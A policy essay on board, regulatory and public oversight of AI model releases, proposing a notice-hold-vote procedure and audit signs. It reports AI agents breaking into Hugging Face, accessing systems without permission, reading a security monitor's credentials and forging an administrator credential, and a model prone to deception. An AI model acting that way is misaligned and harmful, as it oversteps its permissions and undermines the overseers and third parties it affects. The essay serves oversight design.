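Later that month, OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone to deception than earlier models. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a seemingly unilateral decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it.

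The cancellation shows that OpenAI's managers can give up a launch date, but not what would happen if they wanted to go ahead and the committee didn't. Managers may have expected the committee to refuse, especially with Christiano on it, but no public evidence supports that yet.

The attorneys general gave the public one way to find out more by requiring OpenAI to report at least once a year on its progress toward its mission. OpenAI had not published its first report by September 2026, before the restructuring's first anniversary in late October. Not For Private Gain wants these reports to explain when the committee used its powers, what it knew before the Hugging Face break-in, and how many people and how much money it has. Specific numbers would be the most useful part because anyone could compare them from year to year, which a general statement that the committee "received appropriate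 support" would not allow.

### Anthropic's trust and Meta's managers

When Anthropic set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it gave outsiders power over the board instead of over releases. The trustees own no shares themselves, but the trust holds a special class of stock that gave it, in stages, the right to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Christiano was one of the first trustees, before he joined the US government in 2024.

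The trustees can't veto a model. Under Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and another officer decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They had to send the board and the Trust their decision and the evidence before going ahead, but this notice didn't pause the release. To stop it, the trustees would have had to persuade the directors to overrule the executives, or replace directors who refused, and the launch would probably have happened first.

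Over several years, choosing directors may still matter more than delaying a few products, because managers know who will judge them. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Meta had neither kind of body when it published its *Frontier AI Framework* in February 2025. Under the framework, a "leadership team" could approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Meta's board had committees for audit and risk, for privacy, and for pay and nominations, but none for AI safety. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controls about 60% of shareholders' votes, so a director who blocked a release Zuckerberg wanted could expect to lose their seat at the next board election.

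| | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | Meta in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who serves | Directors of the nonprofit | Trustees who own no shares in the company | Managers |
| Direct power over a release | Can halt it | None | Can approve or refuse it |
| Power over the board | The nonprofit appoints the company's directors | Can choose a majority of directors | Zuckerberg controls most votes |
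| Main weakness | Overlapping directors and no known staff | Too slow to stop a launch | No independent check |

OpenAI's design is the best of these for an urgent decision, because it doesn't require anyone to replace a director first. Anthropic's trustees are more independent. A company could combine the two by letting its trustees appoint a small release committee with the power to delay a launch.

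### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to test those controls, an outside auditor to test them again, and an independent board committee to receive everyone's reports and make sure managers fix the problems.

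The accord has no legal force. Basu reports that Donald Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start".

Its four layers had no dates until December 3, when the companies met officials from the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

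| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance |

The board committee's deadline is the least firm. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet. If it meets in January, it may have to review compliance with standards that managers finished that week. Its auditor could have started a month earlier, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

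The accord could change a company like Meta more than it changes OpenAI, which already has a committee. Anthropic would need a committee of directors, because its trustees don't sit on the board. But none of the published commitments gives the committee the power to delay a release, so even an independent committee could only object.

The companies could borrow a rule from financial auditing. Since 2002, US law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board, rather than the company's managers, to appoint, pay and supervise the outside auditor. An auditor whom managers can replace has a reason to be lenient with them. If the new board committees hired the safety auditors themselves, they would get an independent source of facts at almost no extra cost.

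### A checklist before the next urgent release

A board can adopt the following rules by itself, without a new law. They should apply only to major models and any release of weights, because requiring five days of reading before every small fix would do more harm than good.

1. **Independent staff.** The committee hires two or three full-time technical people, and only the committee can dismiss them. OpenAI's committee could ask for them now under the 2025 agreements. They matter more when the company's own testers are in flux. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks in July, which the company disputes.

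2. **Direct access to test results.** The committee's staff see the results when managers do, including failed tests, and any employee can write to the committee. In September The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Outside testers should send the committee their findings unedited. OpenAI has such testers from four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

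3. **Separate advice.** The committee has its own lawyer and at least one technical adviser who doesn't work for the company. A company's lawyer may be very good at explaining why a safeguard isn't strictly required.

4. **A fixed minimum reading time.** Directors get at least five working days with the complete evidence before they vote. A 240-page safety report takes eight hours at two minutes a page, which is a lot to fit around another job. Managers also have to write the report first, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* already argues for structured safety documentation before any large reinforcement learning run continues. If managers change the model during those days, the five days start again for the parts of the evidence affected.

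5. **A written reason for any shortened review.** The manager who wants a faster decision names the people whom waiting would harm and signs the request, and the directors who agree sign it too. The company publishes the document within three months, with any dangerous technical details removed. Trans Union's directors would have had to write that the buyer wanted an answer by Sunday.

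## Giving the public a say when decisions take weeks

The public bears much of the risk when a board misjudges a model, but it can't vote for the directors and has few ways to act quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Astra eight weeks apart, while congressional elections come every two years. A *citizens' assembly*, in which randomly chosen people study a question and make recommendations, usually takes months from the first invitations to the final report.

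Apartment residents who meet once a year have the same problem when their manager wants to cut down a tree between meetings. At the annual meeting, they could forbid him to cut down any tree more than fifty years old, choose a neighbor to watch him during the year, or let him act when he thinks something is urgent and vote on it afterward. Voting afterward works for decisions they can reverse, such as putting up a fence, but not for cutting down a tree.

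### Switzerland's votes on urgent laws

Since 1949, Swiss voters have been able to reject an urgent law after it has taken effect. Before then, parliament could prevent a popular vote on a decree by declaring it urgent, and from the 1930s it did so increasingly often. Rielle (2010), in *Erfolgreiche Initiative setzt den Dringlichkeitskompetenzen des Parlaments Grenzen*, recounts that a citizens' proposal to end this practice lost by 110 to 13 in one chamber of parliament and 19 to 1 in the other. Most of the large parties opposed it, and opponents warned that it would weaken a power the country needed in emergencies. Voters passed it with 50.7% of the vote.

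The constitution that the Swiss Confederation (1999) adopted fifty years later keeps the rule in Article 165:

1. A majority of all members in each chamber can declare a law urgent and bring it into force at once. The law must have an end date.
2. If the law is to last more than a year, opponents can force a popular vote. According to the Swiss Parliament's *Referendum*, they need 50,000 signatures within 100 days.
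3. If they succeed, the law ends one year after parliament passed it, unless voters have approved it by then.
4. Parliament cannot use the urgent procedure to renew a law that voters have rejected.

Opponents have to do the work of forcing a vote, but after that the government needs a majority to keep its law.

Parliament passed the COVID-19 Act on September 25, 2020, and it took effect the next day. Opponents forced three votes on it and lost them all.

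| Vote | What voters decided | Yes | Turnout | Effect of a No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 13, 2021 | The original Act: financial aid and extra government powers | 60.2% | 59.7% | The Act ends on September 25, 2021 |
| November 28, 2021 | Changes from March 2021: COVID certificates, contact tracing, more aid | 62.0% | 65.7% | The changes end by March 19, 2022 |
| June 18, 2023 | An extension of some remaining powers to mid-2024 | 61.9% | 42.5% | Those powers end in mid-December 2023 |

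In June 2021, Swiss voters had to accept or reject the COVID-19 law's aid and the government's powers together. Most opponents objected to the powers, not the aid, but a No would have been expensive. *Swiss government urges voters to back COVID-19 law* quotes the government as saying that more than 100,000 companies and a million people had depended on the aid or still did. Heidelberger explains in *Zustimmung zur bundesrätlichen Politik zur Bewältigung der Covid-19-Pandemie* (2022) that the Swiss People's Party disliked the government's restrictions but made no recommendation because it feared the economic effects of a No.

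The opponents answered that the government could pay the aid without the Act, according to Swissinfo's *Covid-19 law wins endorsement from voters*. But on the government's reading, parliament could have replaced a rejected Act only with ordinary laws, which cannot take effect until the 100 days for collecting signatures have passed. The Act would have ended 104 days after the vote, leaving parliament about four days to pass a replacement.

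Parliament could have avoided this problem by moving the aid into a separate law. The Swiss Federal Council's *Referenden zu dringlich erklärten Bundesgesetzen und Verhältnis zum Erneuerungsverbot* (2024) mentions a motion from March 2021 to do this, which parliament dropped two years later. So the insiders had helped to make it harder for voters to reject the law by tying popular payments to disputed powers.

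Voters faced a clearer question in November, since people had been showing certificates at restaurants since September. But a No would have ended the certificate's legal basis only in March 2022, and the government stopped requiring certificates in February anyway. Swissinfo's *Why the Swiss have voted three times on the Covid-19 law* notes that no pandemic measures remained in place by June 2023. Voters were freest to say No to the extension because refusing it would have done very little harm.

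The government won each time, so these votes don't show how it would have treated a defeat. The Swiss Federal Council identified a loophole the government could have used. Parliament can add urgent amendments before the vote and try to pass them again after a No, because voters never formally rejected them. The council preferred to divide urgent measures among several laws so that voters could reject one and keep the others, but opponents of the whole package would then need 50,000 signatures for each law.

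The three votes took place between six and nine months after parliament acted. On that schedule, Americans would vote on Astra between March and June 2027, by which time OpenAI will probably have replaced it. The Swiss Times' *Initiative for Public Participation in Urgent Laws Fails* reports that a Swiss campaign to require a vote on every urgent law within 100 days collected only 78,125 of the 100,000 signatures it needed. Even 100 days is longer than the gap between OpenAI's two releases. Voting afterward is therefore a poor way to judge a particular model. It would work better for rules that last, such as the federal testing framework that the White House has kept secret.

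### Limits the public sets in advance

Britain has used a slow public process to set limits that specialists can apply quickly. A public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station sat for 340 days between 1983 and 1985. On its recommendation, the safety regulator published *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988) and invited comments. The regulator proposed that no large industrial plant should expose any member of the public to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. Inspectors can compare a plant with that limit without asking the public again.

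A similar limit for AI would be easy to state but very hard to apply. Paul Christiano estimates a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control over AI in the next year. If such a catastrophe killed one person in ten, a figure invented here for illustration, each person's risk of death would be 1 in 250, or 40 times the British limit. Nuclear engineers can estimate risk by testing pumps and counting failures, but the 4% is one expert's judgment about a whole industry, and another expert might say 0.01%.

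AI companies have mostly set their own risk limits. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that 16 of them promised in Seoul in May 2024 to define when a severe risk becomes "intolerable". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asked for public comments on such thresholds. But companies usually define theirs by what a model can do, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that methods for deciding how much overall risk is acceptable are underdeveloped. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no evidence that Google DeepMind had asked the public how much risk people would accept, and gave the company 10% for public and regulatory consultation.

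Citizens' assemblies have discussed AI but have not settled when a company may release a model. In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland met for four days over two weekends. They spent the first day learning about AI, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). They then wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, and called for limits on AI systems' power to make decisions on their own. They also thought AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". Their own report came out three months later, and its recommendations were not binding.

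California's program, Engaged California, is larger but covers a different subject. In 2026 it invited all residents to comment online on AI, and a smaller representative group was due to meet later that year. Digital Watch's *California expands digital democracy platform for AI policy debate* (2026) describes the focus as jobs and the economy, and says the state expects the results to "help guide" its policy. At the University of Edinburgh, 99 people attended a one-day meeting in spring 2026, and one result was a call for a citizens' assembly on AI.

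In an earlier exercise, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot's behavior. Anthropic did train an experimental model on the results, but it chose the question and didn't ask participants whether or when to release anything.

Surveys come closer to the question of release.

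| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, United States, 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules? | 80% for the rules, 9% for speed |
| YouGov for ControlAI, Britain, 2025 | Would you support a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release? | 87% yes |
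| EPFL AI Center, French-speaking Switzerland, 2025 | Should public authorities strictly control the development of AI? | 70% agreed, 12% disagreed |

The table paraphrases the questions. Gallup's is the most useful because it includes a tradeoff. ControlAI's question about proof of safety is easy to support because it leaves out how long the proof would take, and ControlAI campaigns for strict limits on AI. Only about 10% of the people EPFL contacted replied, so its respondents may have had unusually strong opinions. None of the three surveys asked how many days people would be willing to wait, so the results show support for a hold but not how long it should be.

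### What the attorneys general can enforce

An official who already has legal powers can act much faster than an assembly. Voters in California and Delaware elect an attorney general, who is responsible for protecting charitable assets. OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed both attorneys general to accept its restructuring in October 2025. In return, they secured 20 commitments from OpenAI, according to Not For Private Gain.

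Besides the safety committee's power to halt a release, these include several that help the officials themselves:

- OpenAI's leaders have to meet the attorneys general's offices regularly.
- The nonprofit has to give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a reduction in its own special voting rights.
- An attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense.

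If OpenAI breaks the agreements, either attorney general can go to court. But the notice period covers only changes to the company. The attorneys general would have three weeks to respond to a merger, but the published terms don't guarantee them any warning of a model like Astra. They could use the regular meetings to ask to be told of each release decision when the safety committee makes it.

Outsiders can't check most of the commitments. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain judged that OpenAI was keeping five of the 20 and presumed that it was keeping another eight, mainly because nothing public suggested otherwise. Not For Private Gain listed three as potentially broken, including the duty to consider only the mission in safety decisions. The attorneys general can presumably see more, but they haven't disclosed how often the meetings happen or what they cover.

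The officials may soon have another chance to bargain. OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and any plan that reduced the nonprofit's voting rights would start the 21-day period. The two officials have no similar agreement with Google or Meta because, unlike OpenAI, those companies were never charities.

### Employees and outside watchdogs

Officials can act in time only if someone tells them about a problem, and employees usually know first. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had threatened to take back shares from departing employees who wouldn't promise never to criticize it, and OpenAI then dropped the policy. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public. They argued that laws protecting *whistleblowers*, people who report wrongdoing by their employer,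 mostly cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from acts that were not yet illegal.

California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. It protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. But it covers only staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so a product engineer who sees someone skip a test may have to rely on older laws. The law protects reports to officials and managers but not to newspapers.

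The law requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors at least every three months, which is too slow for a release. An employee who filed a report just after GPT-5.6 came out could have seen Astra released before any director read the report. A report about a planned release should reach the board's safety committee within a day, and the employee should be able to send it to the attorney general at the same time.

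Outside groups helped the public learn about the Hugging Face break-in before Astra came out. On August 26, eight days before the release, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, published their own investigation. By then anyone could read that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 had joined the attack. But the public could do little with this information except complain to the company or officials. Watchdogs can write a better complaint using the documents that SB 53 makes companies publish, but they still need an official who can act on it the same week.

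### Expertise, secrecy and delay

Most people can't judge a model's test results. In the EPFL survey, 53% of respondents said they were not very or not at all familiar with AI. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that supporters of citizens' assemblies have to ask which questions an assembly is suited to answer. An assembly would be a poor judge of whether Astra's safeguards work, but it could sensibly decide how much risk to accept for a given benefit, because engineers have no special authority on that. Its answer would have to be precise. The Swiss assembly's call to limit AI's autonomy is too general for a board to use in deciding whether to release Astra. If an assembly chose between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 100,000 risk, specialists would at least have a threshold to test against.

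Telling the public more can also help attackers, especially before a company has fixed a flaw. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret for a fixed time for this reason. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The public rarely needs the most dangerous information. To judge how the government treated Anthropic over Fable, people needed to know that officials gave the company 90 minutes, but they didn't need to know how Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards. An attorney general's experts could examine the technique in confidence.

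Opponents of a product can use consultation to delay it indefinitely. The Swiss rule prevents this kind of delay by leaving the law in force while its opponents collect signatures. A consultation before a release would need a closing date that nobody can extend by asking for more time. Insiders can also cause delays. Rielle recounts that the Swiss government received the proposal for votes on urgent laws in 1946 and set it aside until 1948, partly because it saw no particular urgency.

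Insiders can use a consultation to make a decision they have already reached look legitimate, and this is harder to prevent. The Swiss media treated the result of the June 2021 vote as approval of the government's pandemic policy, although some of the most disputed measures, such as closing restaurants, were based on a different law. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on a climate assembly's proposals "without filter", then weakened or rejected many of them. In 2021 the assembly's members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

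*AB 2103*, a 2026 California bill to make Engaged California permanent, has two useful safeguards. It would bar outside funders from helping to choose the topic or taking part in the discussion, and it would require the state to report each year on what had happened to the previous year's recommendations. A yearly report is too slow for AI companies, but a company could make a stricter promise before an assembly meets. It would adopt the assembly's recommended limit or, within 30 days, publish its reasons for refusing, signed by a named director. It would also release no model above that limit until it had replied.

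## A complete procedure, tested on past cases

A company could write the steps from notice to consequence as a procedure about a page long. The version here is for a board committee, and a regulator's version follows. Day 0 is the planned release date, so day −30 is 30 days earlier. The *certifier* is a head of safety whom managers can't dismiss, and two deputies can stand in.

### Seven rules for a board committee

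1. **Trigger.** Managers must follow the procedure before they give a major model to anyone outside the company, open a new product to the public, or publish weights. They must also follow it before an update that puts a released model 25% above its test scores at the last review. A separate trigger covers incidents. If any model gets into a system it has no permission to use, staff stop the run and report it within 24 hours. They can restart it only after a reviewer from outside the team has read all related reports and signed.
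2. **Notice.** By day −30 a named manager sends the committee a signed notice of the model, its intended users, its safeguards, and the older version that users could fall back on. All test results follow by day −20.
3. **Hold.** Nobody outside the company gets the model before the committee votes, and directors have the complete evidence for at least five working days. For wider use inside the company, the committee's own staff get five working days to review the model.
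4. **Default.** Directors vote by name by day −3. Without a majority in favor, the release waits.
5. **Waiver.** The certifier can give a named group access up to ten days early, for seven days.
6. **Expiry.** Permission ends 90 days after release unless the committee renews it. Because published weights can't expire, managers may ask to publish them only after the model has run as a hosted service for 90 days.
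7. **Consequence.** The engineers who run the servers can't open access without the committee's signed decision. If managers get around this, the company withdraws the model until the review is finished.

The seventh rule matters most when a decision is urgent, because it gives an engineer a document to ask for, as the 1991 law did for CIA lawyers.

### What changes for a regulator

| Part | Regulator's version | Main cost in either version |
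|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The law lists the events, and the regulator updates the thresholds each year | Reviews of some harmless models |
| Notice | The regulator gets it when the board does | More people who could leak it |
| Hold | Government testers get the model at day −30 | Up to 20 days' delay once testing is finished |
| Default | If the regulator misses the date, only a limited release can go ahead | Good releases that wait for a late or divided reviewer |
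| Waiver | An official who doesn't negotiate with the company certifies the emergency | Early users get a model with unfinished tests |
| Expiry | If the regulator is late, existing users keep access but new ones can't join | Four reviews a year, and chips for the older version |
| Consequence | The regulator can close the model to new users and impose fines that grow with revenue | Lost access for customers who did nothing wrong |

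The default differs because managers can press their own directors to meet, but they can't hire testers for a government agency. A law also needs to define the trigger more carefully than a company's own rules do. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations warned that too broad a definition would use up the time of the few people able to do the testing, according to PPC Land (2026).

Several bills in Congress contain parts of this procedure. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. But the law firm King & Spalding notes that officials could not refuse the release or require safeguards. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists a fine of at least $100,000 for each day a noncompliant model stays available. If a company earned $23 million by skipping a two-week review,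 as in the earlier invented example, it could pay the minimum fine for 230 days before losing money.

A House draft, the Great American AI Act, would let developers publish their safety report at the moment of release, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. That would inform the public but leave nobody time to object before release. Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, which both of those bills lack. But their draft would also override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the Senate to preserve the states' right to go further and to require more examination of models before internal and external use.

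### A release in May 2027

Suppose an invented company, Tamarack, wants to release a model on Thursday, May 13, 2027. Its safety committee has five directors.

| Day | Date | What happens | If it doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | April 13 | Managers send the signed notice | The release moves back a day for each day lost |
| −20 | April 23 | Directors and their staff get all test results, including failures | The release moves back in the same way |
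| −14 | April 29 | The committee sends its written questions | Later questions can't postpone the vote unless they concern new evidence |
| −10 | May 3 | Managers answer | The vote moves back |
| −3 | May 10 | Directors vote | The release waits, and the company publishes the names of absent directors |
| 0 | May 13 | Sixty organizations get access | |
| 90 | August 11 | The committee has voted on renewal | Users return to the older version |

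In late April the committee's staff notice that Tamarack tested the safeguards with a different filter from the one it plans to launch. The committee asks about it on April 29, and over the weekend engineers rerun the test with the launch filter, which does slightly worse but still meets the company's standard. On May 10 the directors approve a limited release, four to one. The director who voted no writes that nobody outside the company has tested the model on tasks lasting several days, so the committee makes an outside test of this kind a condition of renewal.

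The committee has 17 days between getting the results and voting, close to the 18-day hold that came out best in the earlier calculation. The public waits longer because a general release needs another vote, which the committee can take from June 3 using evidence from the first 60 organizations. For an ordinary product, those extra three weeks are the timetable's biggest drawback. A committee could reasonably drop that wait for a model that is only slightly better than the one it replaces.

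### The same release with a rival in a hurry

Suppose that on Monday, May 3, a rival announces a launch for that Thursday. Tamarack's chief executive writes to the committee that the company can no longer wait and asks for a general release on the same day.

The certifier refuses the request because it lists customers who might leave but nobody who would be harmed by waiting. Waiting would be expensive, but it is possible, contrary to what the chief executive says.

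On May 4 managers send a narrower request. Attackers are exploiting a type of flaw in hospital software, and the rival's model may help them find more. The managers name 12 companies that make the software and attach three documents:

- a letter from the national cybersecurity agency confirming the attacks
- a test in which Tamarack's model found flaws that the companies' existing tools had missed
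- a list of the safety tests still unfinished, with a temporary safeguard for each

The certifier checks that the 12 companies' customers face serious harm before May 13 and that the model would arrive in time to help. She signs the certificate on May 5, and the companies get access that day. Their access ends on May 12 unless the committee votes on May 10 to replace the certificate with ordinary permission.

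| Who | What they can shorten | Written evidence | When it lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Nothing | | |
| Certifier | The wait for a named group, by up to ten days | A request naming the group, the harm and how the model would help | After seven days |
| Committee | The wait between its vote and the release, by up to three days | A reason signed by the managers and directors who want it | With the permission itself, 90 days after release |

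Only the committee can renew the certificate, by three votes the first time, then four, then five. Neither the certifier nor the committee can shorten the five working days that directors have for reading. In an emergency, 12 companies therefore save eight days, and the other 48 on the list save at most three.

The rival's launch could still change the committee's decision. Tamarack's staff can test the rival's model from May 6. If it has the same dangerous abilities and weaker safeguards, the directors could reasonably approve a general release on May 10, unless the tests have found a danger that only Tamarack's model has.

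The procedure would still hurt Tamarack if its rival had no such rules and beat it to market every time. Managers would resent that, and eventually investors would replace directors who tolerated it. This is the best argument for the regulator's version, which would make both companies wait.

### How the procedure would have worked in three real cases

The table applies the rules to three cases, treating Congress as the overseer in the Iran war.

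| Case | First rule that could have changed the outcome | Date | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Notice | Mid-November 2022 | A launch at least 17 days later, to fewer people |
| Hugging Face break-in | Incident trigger | Late May 2026 | No further evaluations until a reviewer had compared the reports |
| Iran war | Expiry | May 29, 2026 | Authority for the war ends |

#### ChatGPT

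The New York Times reported in 2023 that OpenAI had built ChatGPT in 13 days, partly because executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first. Their fear had some basis, since Anthropic had trained a chatbot in the summer of 2022 and kept it private. A 30-day notice requirement would have delayed ChatGPT's release by at least 17 days.

OpenAI's managers could have argued, and probably believed, that a "research preview" of familiar technology didn't need the board's attention. The Atlantic reported that when staff bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users in five days. The trigger would have covered the launch anyway, because it applies to any new public product.

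But the directors would probably have approved ChatGPT. They would have seen results from tests for false or offensive answers, which couldn't have shown the launch's largest effect, a rush by Google and others to release their own products. The first renewal would have been due on February 28, 2023, when ChatGPT had roughly 100 million users and Microsoft had already announced a chatbot for Bing. Refusing to renew approval then would have been very hard, so the limited first release would have been the more useful protection.

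The notice also has to be honest. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had withheld information from the board for years (Fortune, 2024). A signature doesn't stop a manager from leaving something out, but it makes the omission easier to prove.

#### The Hugging Face break-in

A procedure that covered only releases would have missed this case. OpenAI (2026) described the unreleased model as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The rule for incidents would have applied in late May, when a team saw agents using the internet without permission, and again on July 7, when OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity evaluations.

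Staff could have replied that hacking was the purpose of the test, and they let it continue after the alert on June 27. OpenAI later acknowledged in its *technical report* that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company at first treated the break-in mainly as a security issue and only later attributed it to misaligned models. Under the incident rule, nobody has to decide which it is before stopping the run.

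The procedure would have failed if nobody noticed the event. On June 18 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website that publishes health statistics, and the public learned of it only on September 24 (Ortutay, 2026, in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*). Stopping one run might not have been enough. Axios reports that on July 19 another internal model found signing keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to create an administrator credential. The agents had also read credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool. A stronger rule would stop every run that shares the affected systems, replace all of those systems' passwords and keys, and keep the monitors on machines that the models can't reach.

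How the law defines an incident also matters. California's law would probably not have required a quick report of this break-in. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), would count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt.

#### The Iran war

Thirty days' notice would have been unrealistic for a surprise attack, and the administration could fairly have said that giving notice would warn Iran. The administration would have needed a waiver, but every official with the relevant intelligence worked for the president, who could dismiss most of them. If someone had signed a waiver anyway, it would have lapsed on March 7, a week after the first strikes.

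Congress would then have had to vote to continue the war. If members had voted as they did in April, they would have approved it by one vote in the House and three in the Senate. The 90-day renewal would have been due on May 29. Majorities in both houses opposed the war in the votes closest to that date, so the authorization for it would have ended. Some members might have voted differently if they had expected the vote to stop the fighting.

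The same default would have mattered in September. ABC News' *Senate again fails to adopt Iran War Powers Resolution despite growing criticism* (2026) reported that four Republican senators joined all but one Democrat in voting for a resolution against the war, which failed by one vote. If the war had needed approval from both houses, the House's 220 votes against it would have been enough to block it.

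The procedure would most likely have failed at enforcing the consequence of an expired permission. A company can set its servers to block a release that lacks the committee's signature, but the president still commands the armed forces after his permission expires. To stop him, Congress would have had to cut off the money, and he could have vetoed the law that set up the procedure.

### Signs that oversight has become nominal

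A company can follow every rule on paper while its directors approve whatever managers want. An auditor with access to the records could look for five warning signs.

| Warning sign | What to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Managers use waivers routinely | Waivers with total releases, and the reasons given each time | A year with many real attacks |
| Papers arrive on the day of the vote | When each director first opened the evidence with when they voted | A late correction to a few pages |
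| Managers announce approval before the review | The first public launch date or customer contract with the date of the vote | An announcement that made the launch depend on the review |
| No release ever changes | The plan in each notice with what the company released | Few releases, or managers who fix problems beforehand |
| Small changes never reach the trigger | The current model with the version last reviewed | Slow progress |

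An auditor can check each waiver against what happened next. If most of the 12 companies in the Tamarack example never logged in before May 13, the emergency was probably an excuse. The reasons should also vary from one waiver to the next, because a company that cites the same rival in four waivers has a problem with its schedule.

The number of releases a committee has changed is informative only after it has reviewed many. Suppose a careful committee would change one release in ten. The chance that it changes none of its first five is 59%, so an auditor shouldn't read much into that. The chance falls to 12% for 20 releases and about 1.5% for 40. If the committee still hasn't changed any by then, the auditor should ask to see its questions and find out whether managers altered anything in response.

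The auditor also has to find out who caused a change. Ortutay reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised safety concerns, so the auditor would credit the board committee only if the records showed that it had played a part.

To catch small changes, the auditor should rerun the last review's tests on the current model, since adding up the company's own estimates for each update would repeat any errors in them. The auditor should also check how far updates fall from the threshold. If the trigger is a 25% improvement and many models stop at 23% or 24% while almost none reach 26%, managers are probably planning their updates around the rule.

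Incidents are harder to audit from records, because unreported ones don't appear there. An auditor could stage a harmless breach without warning the team on duty and time how long the report takes to reach the committee. Tamarack's staff would have 24 hours to report it. At OpenAI in 2026, about a month passed between the first sighting of forbidden internet access and the June 27 alert that responders traced to the agents.
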